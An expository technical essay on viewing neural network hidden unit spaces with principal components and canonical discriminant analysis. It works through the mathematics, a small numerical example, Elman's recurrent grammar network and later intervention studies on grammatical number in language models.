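# Viewing high-dimensional neural network spaces in two or three axes with principal components and canonical discriminant analysis

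## The space a unit reads from, and two ways to choose a view of it

Principal components analysis (PCA) and canonical discriminant analysis (CDA) are statistical methods that find a few axes on which to plot high-dimensional data. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used both on artificial neural networks, whose inner layers turn every input into a list of tens, hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Picturing high dimensions*, the opening chapter of an online book on data visualisation, traces PCA to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933, and identifies Fisher's 1936 discriminant analysis as its extension to data in known groups.

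The same chapter compares such a drawing to a shadow puppet. The viewer sees a flat shape on the wall and guesses at the solid object that cast it, and the quality of the guess depends on the position of the light. A neural network also uses the points to compute an output, and the differences that stand out in a drawing may have no effect on that output. So it helps to begin with what a single unit does with the numbers it receives.

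### Units, weights and boundaries

A neural network consists of simple computing elements called units, arranged in layers. Each unit receives a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the products and a constant b, called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the total z to produce its activation. In the networks of the 1980s and early 1990s, this function was usually the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Training makes many small changes to the weights and biases to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones.

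The total is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x is the list of inputs, b is the bias, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The unit's input space has one axis for each number the unit receives, so each list of inputs is a point in that space. The points where w·x + b = 0 form the unit's boundary. With two inputs the boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and with n it is a hyperplane, a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions. The total is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

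The list w is a direction in this space, perpendicular to the boundary, and (w·x + b)/|w| is the signed distance of the point x from the boundary. This distance is the only property of x that affects the unit's activation, so two points far apart get the same activation if they are equally far from the boundary on the same side. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary in place and makes the sigmoid ten times as steep across it.

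A hidden layer lies between a network's inputs and its outputs. For each input to the network, the units of a hidden layer produce a list of values called the activation vector, and the space of all such vectors is the hidden unit space. The units of the next layer receive these values, so hidden unit space is their input space. *Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005) gives the formulas for both layers of a small network. The two formulas have the same form, with hidden values in the second where the first has inputs. Whatever holds for points and boundaries in the network's input space therefore also holds in hidden unit space.

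The logic function XOR ("exclusive or"), for example, should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square. The two that should give 1 are at opposite corners, so no single line separates them from the other two. A network can solve this with two hidden units whose boundaries are x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 = 0. For simplicity, assume each unit has activation 1 on the positive side of its boundary and 0 on the other. In hidden unit space, the input (0, 0) then maps to (0, 0), (1, 1) maps to (1, 1), and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) map to (1, 0). An output unit can now separate (1, 0) from the other two points with a single line, h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 = 0.

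The output unit's boundary is no longer one straight line when mapped back to the original square, because its positive side is the strip between the two hidden boundaries. Such figures become intricate with more layers. Bayesian and Neural Systems (2018) put an interactive drawing of this online, in which the lines of later layers branch off those of earlier ones. Each unit's boundary is flat only in the space that the unit reads from, which is the main reason for looking at hidden unit space.

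When a hidden layer has just two units, its space can be plotted without choosing axes. Chan (1991) built small networks with two hidden units so that the hidden layer's encoding could be drawn. The networks were encoders, which receive one of several patterns and have to reproduce it at the output after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. Four patterns gave four points near the corners of a square. With six or eight patterns, the points lay roughly on a circle. Chan noted that a single straight line can separate any one point on a circle from all the others. The output layer required this because each output unit had to switch on for only one pattern.

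If this explanation is right, the points should no longer need to form a circle when several output units switch on for each pattern, because no line has to isolate a single point. Chan tried patterns with two active units out of four. With five such patterns, one point sat in the middle of the others, and the output units' boundaries, drawn in the same plot, still separated the patterns correctly. Training failed with six patterns. Munro (1992), in *Visualizations of 2-D hidden unit space*, likewise found highly symmetrical arrangements in encoders with two hidden units, and also reported that the usual solution to XOR collapses the patterns onto a one-dimensional curve. The hand-made network above has the same property if its units are sigmoids, because both units depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂, so the hidden point moves along one curve as the sum varies.

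### What two inputs allow, and what more inputs do to it

Drawing boundaries was itself a research tool in the early 1990s. *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator for neural network research* (Pratt and Nicodemus, 1994) describes a program that shows a network's hyperplanes moving during training. Pratt and Nicodemus recommended looking for an idea in two-input networks, where the geometry is visible, and then testing the resulting method on higher-dimensional problems.

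Pratt works through one such case in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, which asks why a network that starts from the weights of an earlier, related task sometimes learns the new task more slowly than one that starts from random weights. Pratt gave one of three hidden units large weights, as if they had come from an earlier task, and drew the three units' boundaries as lines over the two input features at successive epochs (passes through the training examples). That unit's line hardly moved, and training took about 3,100 epochs, against about 600 from a random start. Each update to a unit's weights is multiplied by y(1 − y), where y is the unit's activation, and large weights push y so close to 0 or 1 that this factor almost vanishes.

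Pratt shrank the weights of boundaries that do little to separate the new data, while leaving the boundaries in place. The small problem then took 390 epochs. The idea came from a drawing of three lines, and Pratt then tested it without drawings by comparing the method with random starts on seven tasks, including vowel recognition, heart disease diagnosis and chess endgames, with 100 runs for each condition. Networks that used the method learned faster on six of the tasks and at the same speed on the other.

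Other kinds of diagram were available for units with more than three inputs. Craven and Shavlik surveyed them in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1992) because networks encode what they have learned in many real-valued parameters, which makes them hard to understand. Tzeng and Ma list five types from the survey: Hinton diagrams, bond diagrams, hyperplane diagrams, response-function plots and trajectory diagrams. *Preliminary Research*, a project report that reproduces examples from the survey, describes a Hinton diagram as showing every weight as a box, white for positive and black for negative, with an area proportional to the weight's size. A bond diagram shows the weights as triangles that point along the network's connections.

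Both diagrams can show a unit with many inputs because they depict the weights and not the input space. They therefore show no data points. A reader can see that the fourth weight is large and negative, but not which inputs fall on each side of the boundary.

Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, used a trajectory diagram to follow the weights of a hidden unit with six inputs during training. They drew each weight as an arrow along its own spoke from a common centre, then added the arrows. The sum is a single dot, which traces a path as training proceeds. (Elsewhere in this report, a trajectory is a path of activations while a trained network processes a sequence.) In successful runs, the paths of the two hidden units either matched or ran in opposite directions, and in failed runs, one of the units usually went astray early on.

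Wejchert and Tesauro point out that above two dimensions the dot's position does not identify the weights. With six evenly spaced spokes, for instance, six equal weights cancel out and put the dot at the centre, as do six zero weights. Their diagram is a projection whose axes come from the layout of the spokes, not from the data or the task.

An analyst who distrusts such a layout could plot the hidden units two at a time. For n units this takes n(n − 1)/2 plots, which is 2,415 for 70 units and 44,850 for 300. At ten seconds a plot, the first set takes almost seven hours to view and the second more than five days of continuous viewing. Even the complete set can miss things, because each plot shows only two of the original axes. *Picturing high dimensions* illustrates this with four body measurements of three species of penguin. The six pairwise plots show the three species and one unusual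 bird. In projections that combine several measurements, the species are further apart, the unusual bird is further from its neighbours than the pairwise plots suggest, and a few more unusual birds appear.

The problem is, if anything, worse for hidden units than for penguins, because training does not reserve one unit for each property of the input. A unit in the next layer usually has sizeable weights on many hidden units, so the direction w it responds to lies at an angle to all the axes. We therefore need a way to pick oblique axes. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, lists "dimensionality reduction and scatter plots" as one of its six broad techniques for visualising deep networks.

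### A projection is not a slice

A projection draws every point x at the position (u₁·x, u₂·x), where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. It shows all the points but keeps only these two numbers for each. A slice fixes all the other coordinates at chosen values and shows only the points with exactly those values. The two methods can give different but correct pictures of the same shape. For example, a hollow doughnut projected along the axis through its hole appears as a ring, while a slice containing that axis shows two small separate circles.

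Slices suit functions, such as the activation of a unit, which have a value at every position, but they suit data badly. A two-dimensional slice of a 70-dimensional hidden unit space fixes 68 coordinates, and two activation vectors are very unlikely to agree on all of them. Hidden layers are therefore usually pictured by projection. *Picturing high dimensions* warns that projected points pile up near the centre as the dimension rises. For points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the typical distance from the centre along any one axis is about 0.45 in three dimensions and about 0.10 in a hundred, even though in a hundred dimensions nearly all of the points lie close to the surface of the ball. A dense middle in such a plot may therefore reveal little about the network.

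The difference matters most when someone wants to add a unit's boundary to the picture. In a slice along the first two axes, with the other coordinates fixed at c₃, …, cₙ, the boundary is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + (b + w₃c₃ + … + wₙcₙ) = 0,

which is a straight line unless w₁ and w₂ are both zero. But the term in brackets changes with the fixed values, and the line shifts with it. If the analyst draws this line over projected data points, whose other coordinates are all different, some of the points may appear on the wrong side.

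In a two-dimensional projection, a unit's boundary appears as a line only if its weight vector w lies in the plane of the view. In general, w = p + r, where p lies in that plane and r is perpendicular to it. If r is zero, w·x depends only on the two coordinates shown, and the boundary appears as the line p·x + b = 0, separating the unit's two sides. If r is not zero, moving a point along r, forward or backward, doesn't change its position in the view, but w·x + b rises or falls steadily and passes through zero at some stage. Every position in the view therefore corresponds to points on the boundary and on both sides of it, so the hyperplane's projection covers the whole view.

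This applies to the full space, but real activation vectors occupy only part of it. If r·x varies little among the actual points, the two sides overlap only in a narrow band around the line p·x + b + a = 0, where a is the average of r·x, and the view is a fair guide to what the unit does. If r·x varies a lot, two points that coincide in the picture may produce opposite responses in the next layer. An analyst can tell which case holds by computing p and r for the unit, but not from a scatter plot alone.

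### Principal components analysis

PCA uses the points and nothing else. The analyst subtracts the mean m from each of the N activation vectors, so that the cloud of points sits on the origin, and forms the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix C is a square table with one row and one column for each unit. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit (the average squared deviation from the unit's mean), and each other entry measures how two units vary together. The variance of the points along any direction u of length 1 is uᵀCu. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance.

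Finding it is a standard problem in calculus. Maximising uᵀCu under the condition uᵀu = 1 leads to the equation

Cu = λu,

which makes u an eigenvector of C, that is, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that the eigenvalue λ equals the variance along u, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and it belongs to the second-largest eigenvalue. The rest follow in the same way. C is symmetric, which guarantees a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

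The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the cloud, so the share of variance in a two-axis view is (λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁ + … + λₙ). By Pythagoras, a point's squared distance from the mean is its squared distance within the plane of the view plus its squared distance from that plane. The plane with the most spread inside it is therefore also the plane closest to the points, and a share of 90% means that the view loses 10% of the squared distance from the mean, summed over all points. The share does not measure how much of what the network computes is visible.

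Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on feedforward networks, point out that PCA ignores classes, and that large variation in data can come from noise or from signals irrelevant to the task. They illustrate this with two cases. In the first, most of the variance comes from the gap between the class means, so PCA finds a direction that separates the classes. In the second, the classes differ along a minor direction, and keeping only the first component discards that difference.

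### Canonical discriminant analysis

CDA, which many textbooks call linear discriminant analysis, needs a label for every point. Suppose that the labels divide the points into K groups, and that group k has nₖ points with mean mₖ. Three matrices describe the spread:

- within groups: W = Σₖ Σ (x − mₖ)(x − mₖ)ᵀ, where the inner sum runs over the points of group k;
- between groups: B = Σₖ nₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ;
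- in total: S = Σ (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ, over all points.

It follows from the definitions that S = W + B. (Reed and Marks weight the groups by probability instead of counting points, which changes the scale of all three matrices but not the axes.) S is also N times the covariance matrix C, so PCA is an analysis of S, while CDA uses the labels to split S into W and B.

Along a direction v the spread between groups is vᵀBv and the spread within groups is vᵀWv. CDA looks for the direction with the largest quotient of the two. The condition for a maximum is Bv = λWv, or

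W⁻¹Bv = λv,

so the canonical components are the eigenvectors of W⁻¹B, in order of their eigenvalues. Here λ is the ratio of between-group to within-group spread. The separation ratio B/S, which is easier to read because it runs from 0 to 1, equals λ/(1 + λ). It is 0 when the group means coincide along the axis and 1 when every group falls on a single value.

CDA yields at most K − 1 axes that show any separation between groups, or as many as there are units if that is fewer. The K − 1 limit holds because the K deviations mₖ − m, weighted by group size, add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. Three groups give two axes, enough for a flat plot. Two groups give only one, so a flat plot needs a second axis from another source, such as PCA.

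Canonical axes need not be perpendicular. Reed and Marks call the eigenvectors orthogonal, but this is true only relative to W: two axes v₁ and v₂ with different eigenvalues satisfy v₁ᵀWv₂ = 0, which makes v₁ᵀv₂ = 0 only in special cases. For example, if W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and B has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 5), the canonical axes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which meet at 45 degrees. CDA is equivalent to stretching and squeezing the space until the within-group spread is the same in every direction, then running PCA on the group means, each weighted by its number of points. The axes are perpendicular in the stretched space, but generally not after the stretching is undone. Plotting programs usually draw them at right angles anyway, so distances in a CDA plot are not distances in hidden unit space.

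The other technical condition is that W must have an inverse. It has none if some direction shows no spread within any group, as happens when a hidden unit is stuck at one value or two units always agree. W also has no inverse when there are too few points. The deviations from each group's mean sum to zero, so with N points in K groups they span at most N − K dimensions. For 70 hidden units and five groups, the analyst needs at least 75 activation vectors, and preferably many more.

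### Eight points seen both ways

A small example shows how much the two methods can differ. Three hidden units, whose values can be negative, have the following activation vectors for eight inputs.

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1.5) | (4, 2, −0.5) |
| (4, −2, 0.5) | (4, −2, −1.5) |
| (−4, 2, 0.5) | (−4, 2, −1.5) |
| (−4, −2, 1.5) | (−4, −2, −0.5) |

Each point of group B is the neighbouring point of group A with 2 subtracted from the third coordinate. The overall mean is (0, 0, 0), and the group means are (0, 0, 1) for A and (0, 0, −1) for B. The products of different coordinates sum to zero, so the matrices S, W and B are diagonal, and both methods return the original axes in some order.

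| Axis | Total S | Within W | Between B | Share of variance | B/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | 128 | 0 | 75.3% | 0 |
| Second | 32 | 32 | 0 | 18.8% | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5.9% | 0.8 |

PCA ranks the axes by their values in the S column. The first two components are the first two coordinates, which together account for 160 of 170, or 94.1%, of the variance. This view shows four dots, each made up of one point of A and one point of B at the same position. It therefore gives no sign that there are two groups, even though it is excellent by the usual standard of variance explained.

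CDA compares the columns for B and W. Two groups give only one canonical component, which here is the third axis, with an eigenvalue of 8/2 = 4 and a B/S of 4/5 = 0.8. Along this axis, the points of group A lie at 0.5 and 1.5 and those of group B at −0.5 and −1.5, so a cut at zero separates the groups without error.

A unit in the next layer with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0 has a total equal to the third coordinate, which is positive for all of A and negative for all of B. Its weight vector is perpendicular to the plane of the PCA view, so the view hides the only distinction the unit makes, and the unit's boundary does not appear as a line. A unit with w = (1, 0, 2) and b = 0 also has a weight vector outside the plane. For these eight points, however, the third coordinate adds or subtracts at most 3 while the first adds or subtracts 4, so the total always has the same sign as the first coordinate.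 The PCA view therefore shows the two sides of that unit correctly for these points, but it would fail for a ninth at (1, 0, −1).

With different labels, CDA gives the worse view of the same points. Group P now contains the points whose first two coordinates have the same sign, and group Q contains those whose first two have opposite signs. In the PCA view, P clearly occupies two opposite corners of a rectangle and Q the other two. The group means are (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5), which differ only in the third coordinate, so CDA picks the third axis again, this time with a B/S of 2/10 = 0.2. The points of P and Q alternate along that axis. Reed and Marks note that CDA treats each class as one roundish blob with a mean and a spread, so it can go wrong when a class consists of several clusters. They suggest supplying cluster labels instead of class labels, which requires the analyst to know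 the clusters beforehand.

### Spread, or somebody's labels

An analyst who relies on PCA assumes that the directions in which the activations vary most are the ones that matter. Those directions depend on the scale of each unit. Multiplying the third coordinate of the eight points by ten raises its sum of squares from 10 to 1,000. That coordinate becomes the first principal component, and the PCA view, which had hidden the groups, now shows them. If the next layer's weights on that unit are divided by ten, the network still computes the same function. The CDA eigenvalue stays at 4 because the change of scale affects W and B alike. Spread is the right thing to look at for some networks. Reed and Marks mention the linear autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input through a narrow layer and itself performs a form of PCA. For a network with another task, the assumption needs evidence other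 than the plot.

CDA's assumption is in its labels, which the analyst chooses. Inputs might be labelled by the correct answer, by part of speech, or by the day of the week they were collected. Reed and Marks again describe a favourable case, in which a network with one hidden layer of linear units, trained to give one output for each class, carries out a form of discriminant analysis. If the labels are the classes that a network learned to tell apart, there is some reason to expect the canonical axes to resemble directions that the next layer's units depend on. There is no such reason with other labels, but CDA will still find the axis that best separates them.

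How well that axis appears to separate the groups depends on the number of points as well as on the network. If there are at least as many units as points and the activation vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), then for any labelling, even a meaningless one, some direction puts each group on a single value and gives a B/S of exactly 1. The standard calculation fails in this case because W has no inverse. With somewhat more points than units, the calculation works, but much of the spurious separation remains. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels, a random-label control that researchers applied to a reading network, shows how much spurious separation to expect. PCA uses no labels, so a doubtful PCA view needs other checks, such as looking at further components or at moving views.

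## Elman's grammar network seen along its principal components

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the structured representations that language requires. Jeffrey Elman replied with networks trained on sentences. His conference paper *Structured Representations and Connectionist Models* locates this structure in hidden unit space and in the trajectories through it. His 1989 technical report, *Representation and Structure in Connectionist Models*, used principal components to look for it, and *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) includes a detailed set of views along these components. The axes range from the first principal component to the eleventh, which casts some doubt on the idea that the directions of greatest spread are the ones to look at.

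### Predicting the next word

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which receives a sentence one word at a time. At each step, 70 hidden units combine the current word with a copy of their activations from the previous step. The copy is stored in "context units" and is the network's only memory of earlier words. The network then produces an activation for every word that might come next. Two smaller layers, one below the main hidden layer and one above it, compress the word patterns.

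The activations of the 70 hidden units feed into the layer above, which leads to the prediction, and back into the hidden units at the next step. A difference between two hidden activation vectors may therefore have no effect on the current prediction but still change a later one.

The network's only task was to predict the next word. Each word switched on a single input unit, chosen at random, so nothing in the input marked "boy" and "boys" as related, or either of them as a noun. Elman gives the size of the lexicon as 23 items, though his printed grammar has 24: eight common nouns, the names John and Mary, twelve verb forms, "who" and the full stop. The grammar has no articles, and its rules are few:

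- A verb agrees in number with its subject.
- "Chase" and "feed" require a direct object, "see" and "hear" allow one, and "walk" and "live" exclude one.
- A common noun may take a relative clause beginning with "who", and the nouns in that clause may take relative clauses of their own.

The third rule makes the other two harder to learn. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" has to agree with "dog", even though "boys" is closer. "Feed" is followed by "sees" instead of a noun because its object, "dog", came earlier. The rule also allows sentences such as "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

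In pilot work, the network failed to learn when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with 10,000 sentences shown five times. The first phase had no relative clauses. Over the next three, the share of sentences with relative clauses rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, and the average sentence length rose from 3.92 to 6.02 words.

Elman then froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences. Several words can follow at most points, so an ideal network would activate each possible next word in proportion to its probability. Elman therefore compared the outputs with probabilities he had calculated from counts for each context. The error was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activates all words equally. The cosine of the angle between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.852,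 where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The standard deviation was 0.259, which is large for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, so a minority of the predictions must have been much worse than the average.

Individual predictions followed the grammar. After "boy" the network activated singular verbs and "who", and after "boys" it activated plural verbs and "who". It expected a full stop after "boy lives", a noun after "boy chases", and either of the two after "boy sees". After "boys who Mary chases" it expected the verb of the main clause and not an object for "chases", and the verb had the number of the first noun. (Elman's text calls this verb singular, evidently a slip, because "boys" is plural.)

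### Why Elman went beyond cluster diagrams

At the time, researchers usually examined hidden activations with a cluster diagram, a tree that places similar activation vectors on neighbouring branches. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989) used one effectively in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units on letter strings from a small grammar, which generates a string by moving from node to node and emitting a letter at each move. The trained network accepted every one of 20,000 grammatical strings and rejected every ungrammatical string among 130,000 random ones.

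In a tree diagram that clustered the network's hidden activations, the branches matched the nodes of the grammar. Vectors that led to the same predictions were grouped together, regardless of which letter the network had just received. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues knew the nodes in advance, so they could check the tree against them.

Elman had published cluster diagrams too, but he saw two limits in them. They show the space only indirectly, because a tree shows which vectors are similar but not where they lie. They also play down movement between states. A state may matter because of the states that can follow it, and Elman thought that much of the network's grammatical knowledge might lie in this movement, since a grammatical sentence takes the network through a series of permitted states. He therefore wanted to watch the activation vector move as each word came in.

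Elman expected the important dimensions to cut across the individual units, so he rotated the axes with PCA. By his description, he ran the training set through the trained network and analysed the hidden activations. The axes therefore come from thousands of training sentences rather than the handful he plotted, which removes one way of being misled by the plots. He graphs the 70 eigenvalues but does not state how much of the variance any component he uses explains.

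### The number of the subject, along component 2

Elman ran "boys hear boys" and "boy hears boys" through the network, recorded the activation vector after every word, and followed the two trajectories along various principal components. The second component appeared to mark whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. His graph plots component 2 against word position, so it shows only one dimension of hidden unit space. The two lines have nearly the same shape, but they lie slightly apart at the first word and come together once the network has received the verb. According to Elman, they converge because nothing after the main verb depends on the subject's number.

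The next pair is a better test, because the network has to hold on to the number for longer:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

Neither sentence was in the training data. Both contain the words "who boys chase", so any gap between the lines at those words must come from the first noun, carried forward by the context units. In the plot, the gap lasts until the main verb and then closes. Elman concluded that component 2 is important for marking the subject's number.

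If the network predicts "chases" in one sentence and "chase" in the other after the same three words, we can conclude without a plot that the two activation vectors differ. The plot shows that at least some of the difference lies along component 2.

In this grammar, the network needs the number of the first noun to predict the next word after "boy", and again after "boy who", because the next word could be "chases". After "boy who boys", the number of the first noun is irrelevant because the next verb has to agree with "boys". It is needed again one word later, so the gap in the plot spans just one word at which the network stores the number without using it. Even one such word is of some interest, because Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks retain early information fairly easily when it is relevant at every step in between, and tend to lose it otherwise.

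The gap on component 2 closes after the main verb, but this is weaker evidence, because the two states may still differ on the other 69 components according to the subject's number.

### Three classes of verb, along components 1 and 3

To compare verb classes, Elman plotted "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" as paths in the plane of components 1 and 3. The subject nouns appear at the upper right and the object nouns below them. The three verbs lie at different places, and Elman says this systematic displacement reflects whether each verb takes an object. Component 4, which he did not plot, separates nouns from verbs.

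The separation of subjects from objects is informative because the word is always "boy" and only its role in the sentence changes. But the plot contains only eight words, and all three sentences begin with "boy". If each sentence started from the same context activations, the three subject points are identical.

The evidence on verb classes is weaker because the plot has only one verb from each class. "Walks", "sees" and "chases" switch on different input units, so their activation vectors would probably differ even if the network had learned nothing about objects. Adding "lives", "hears" and "feeds" to the plot would help show whether the plane separates verb classes or only individual words. If it separates classes, "feeds" should lie near "chases" and "lives" near "walks". There is no reason to expect this if it separates only individual words. The network's predictions show that it distinguishes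 the classes, but not that it does so in this plane.

### Clauses within clauses, along components 1 and 11

The last set of plots is the most striking and uses the least obvious axes. Elman followed four sentences along components 1 and 11:

- boy chases boy
- boy chases boy who chases boy
- boy who chases boy chases boy
- boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy

Only the first of the four sentences was in the training data. All four use the same three words, so word choice cannot explain why one "boy" lies far from another.

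In the first sentence, the subject is at the lower left, the verb is above it and further to the left, and the object is near the upper middle. In the next two sentences, the main clause follows roughly the same path, and the relative clause repeats the shape of that path further to the left and slightly lower. Each relative clause lies closer to the noun it describes, whether subject or object. In the fourth sentence, the second relative clause repeats the shape again, shifted further.

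Elman inferred that the network represents the depth of a clause by displacement, with each clause following the same path in a different region of the space. If so, the network can apply the same grammar at several levels, which would answer the charge that its representations lack structure. It would also explain why, as Elman reports, the representation degraded after about three levels of embedding, since the displacements have to fit into a limited space and stay distinguishable. Predictions suffered most in sentences where one clause interrupts another, because the network then has to return to the outer subject and predict a verb that agrees with it.

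In the fourth sentence, however, each relative clause comes at the end of the one before, and no later word depends on anything in the earlier clauses. The network could have treated every "who chases boy" as a repetition of the last one without making its predictions any worse. Elman noted that it still represented the two relative clauses differently. He cites a similar result from Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, whose network encoded both the current node of its grammar and the path it had taken there, although the task did not require it to encode the path.

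This observation weakens the inference from the other plots. If networks of this type retain distinctions that are unnecessary for their task, a clear displacement in a plot does not show that the network uses that displacement.

### Components chosen after the fact

Using component 11 can be reasonable, because an axis with a small share of the variance can still show an important distinction, as the third axis did in the eight-point example.

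The problem is how the component was chosen. Elman advises starting with the components that have the largest eigenvalues. Anyone who does so will go through 45 pairs among the first ten components before reaching a pair that includes the eleventh, and some of these views are likely to look orderly by chance.

In the two sentences with "who boys chase", the two lines have to stay in the same order at four successive words. As a rough calculation, suppose that a component has nothing to do with number and that a coin toss decides which line is higher at each word. The order then stays the same with a probability of 1/8, so about nine of the 70 components would pass by chance. The lines also have to meet after the main verb, which would rule out some of the nine. But activations carry over from word to word, so an accidental gap would tend to last longer than it would with coin tosses. Component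 2 was at least one of the first places to look, and it behaved as expected in both pairs of sentences.

A fairer test would choose the components using some sentences and then measure the same pattern in others. Elman partly addresses this for embedded clauses by stating that the pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, but he doesn't say how many there were or how closely they matched. Comparing the results with an untrained network would also help, because the activation vector after "boy" depends on the previous vector even without training, so random weights would also produce some displacement between clauses. PCA can also produce smooth, regular paths from random data.

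Elman raised a different limitation. PCA is linear, but the next layer may combine the components non-linearly, so PCA "may give an incomplete picture of the actual computation". For instance, a unit in a later layer might respond only when two components are both high or both low. Neither component alone would then predict the unit's activation, and someone who examined them one at a time would dismiss both.

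Elman also did not intervene on the network, which would have been the most direct test of component 2. After "boy who boys chase", one could move the activation vector only along component 2, to the value it has after "boys who boys chase". If the network relies on this component for the subject's number, its prediction should switch from "chases" to "chase". Moving the other 69 components to their values after "boys who boys chase", while leaving component 2 alone, should then leave the prediction unchanged.

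### Later interventions on grammatical number

Researchers have since run experiments of this kind on language models, using the same grammatical phenomenon. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found a linear encoding of the subject's number in BERT and changed it, which had predictable effects on how accurately the model conjugated verbs.

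Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. PCA looks only for directions along which the activations vary, while his method also requires that the model's preference between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were" be sensitive to those directions. He found a single axis for grammatical number in the late layers of each of the six models.

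Schiffman measured agreement as the probability that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model always gets the order wrong. When he removed every direction except the one axis, the value stayed at 0.91 or above. Removing the axis lowered it to 0.25 or below, and reversing the activations along the axis lowered it to 0.10 or below. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, the reversal cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

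A strong effect on these verbs is not surprising, because the method used their scores to find the axis. But the reversal also disrupted agreement in verbs the method had not used. One model, for instance, wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides".

Schiffman also tried principal components, and they did not pass both tests, keeping a direction and removing it. This shows that number agreement can depend on a single direction that PCA fails to isolate because it considers only spread. Elman's component 2 might still have passed, since his network was far smaller and had a much simpler task.

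Interventions also need controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a counterpart to the random-label control that keeps the sentences but replaces the target verbs with arbitrary words. The effect of an intervention specific to grammatical number should not carry over to these words.

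Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, examined a small model, Pythia-70M, in more detail. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a short list of "features", each with its own direction and strength. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. Singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model represents the singular as the absence of a plural mark. They report similar results for two larger models.

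They also found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb. As Elman's fourth sentence suggested, some distinctions present in the activations make no difference to the behaviour in question. A plot of any plural-marking feature that doesn't affect the verb would separate singular from plural nouns just as clearly as a plot of one that does.

One of Solinsky and Pakhomov's features shows that a successful intervention can also mislead. Setting it to a high value on the last word before the verb strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But in sentences such as "The man that the dog bites", which have the same structure as Elman's "boy who boys chase", its ordinary values followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause, so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree with its subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a candidate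 must also, without intervention, take clearly separate values in singular and plural contexts. Elman's plots show such values for component 2 in two pairs of sentences, but Elman did not intervene on the component.

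## Networks for logic functions and for scenes, seen by canonical discriminant analysis

Elman computed principal components first and then looked for a meaning in each. Janet Wiles, of the University of Queensland, and her co-authors instead chose tasks small enough to list everything a network had to tell apart, labelled each activation vector accordingly, and only then applied CDA. Wiles and Bloesch (1992), in *Operators and curried functions*, studied a network that computes logic functions, and Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, studied one that encodes simple visual scenes. Both papers show clear clusters, which may reflect what the networks learned or only the labels and the design of the tasks.

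### One network for three logic functions

The logic network's input is a stream of symbols drawn from AND, OR, XOR, 0 and 1. Each symbol is a pattern over three input units, for example 011 for AND. A function symbol sets the function the network computes from then on, and the network applies it to each new bit and its own previous output. For the stream "XOR 1 1 0 1" the correct outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

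The output starts at 1 after AND and at 0 after OR or XOR, so the first bit always comes out unchanged. With AND, the output stays at 1 until the first 0 arrives; with OR, it stays at 0 until the first 1 arrives; and with XOR, it is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd.

To do this for a stream of any length, a device needs to store only the current function and the last output. Wiles and Bloesch call the six possible combinations A1, A0, R1, R0, X1 and X0, where R stands for OR. These are the states of a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the symbols it receives.

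| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A0 | A1 |
| A0 | A0 | A0 |
| R1 | R1 | R1 |
| R0 | R0 | R1 |
| X1 | X1 | X0 |
| X0 | X0 | X1 |

From any state, AND leads to A1, OR to R0 and XOR to X0.

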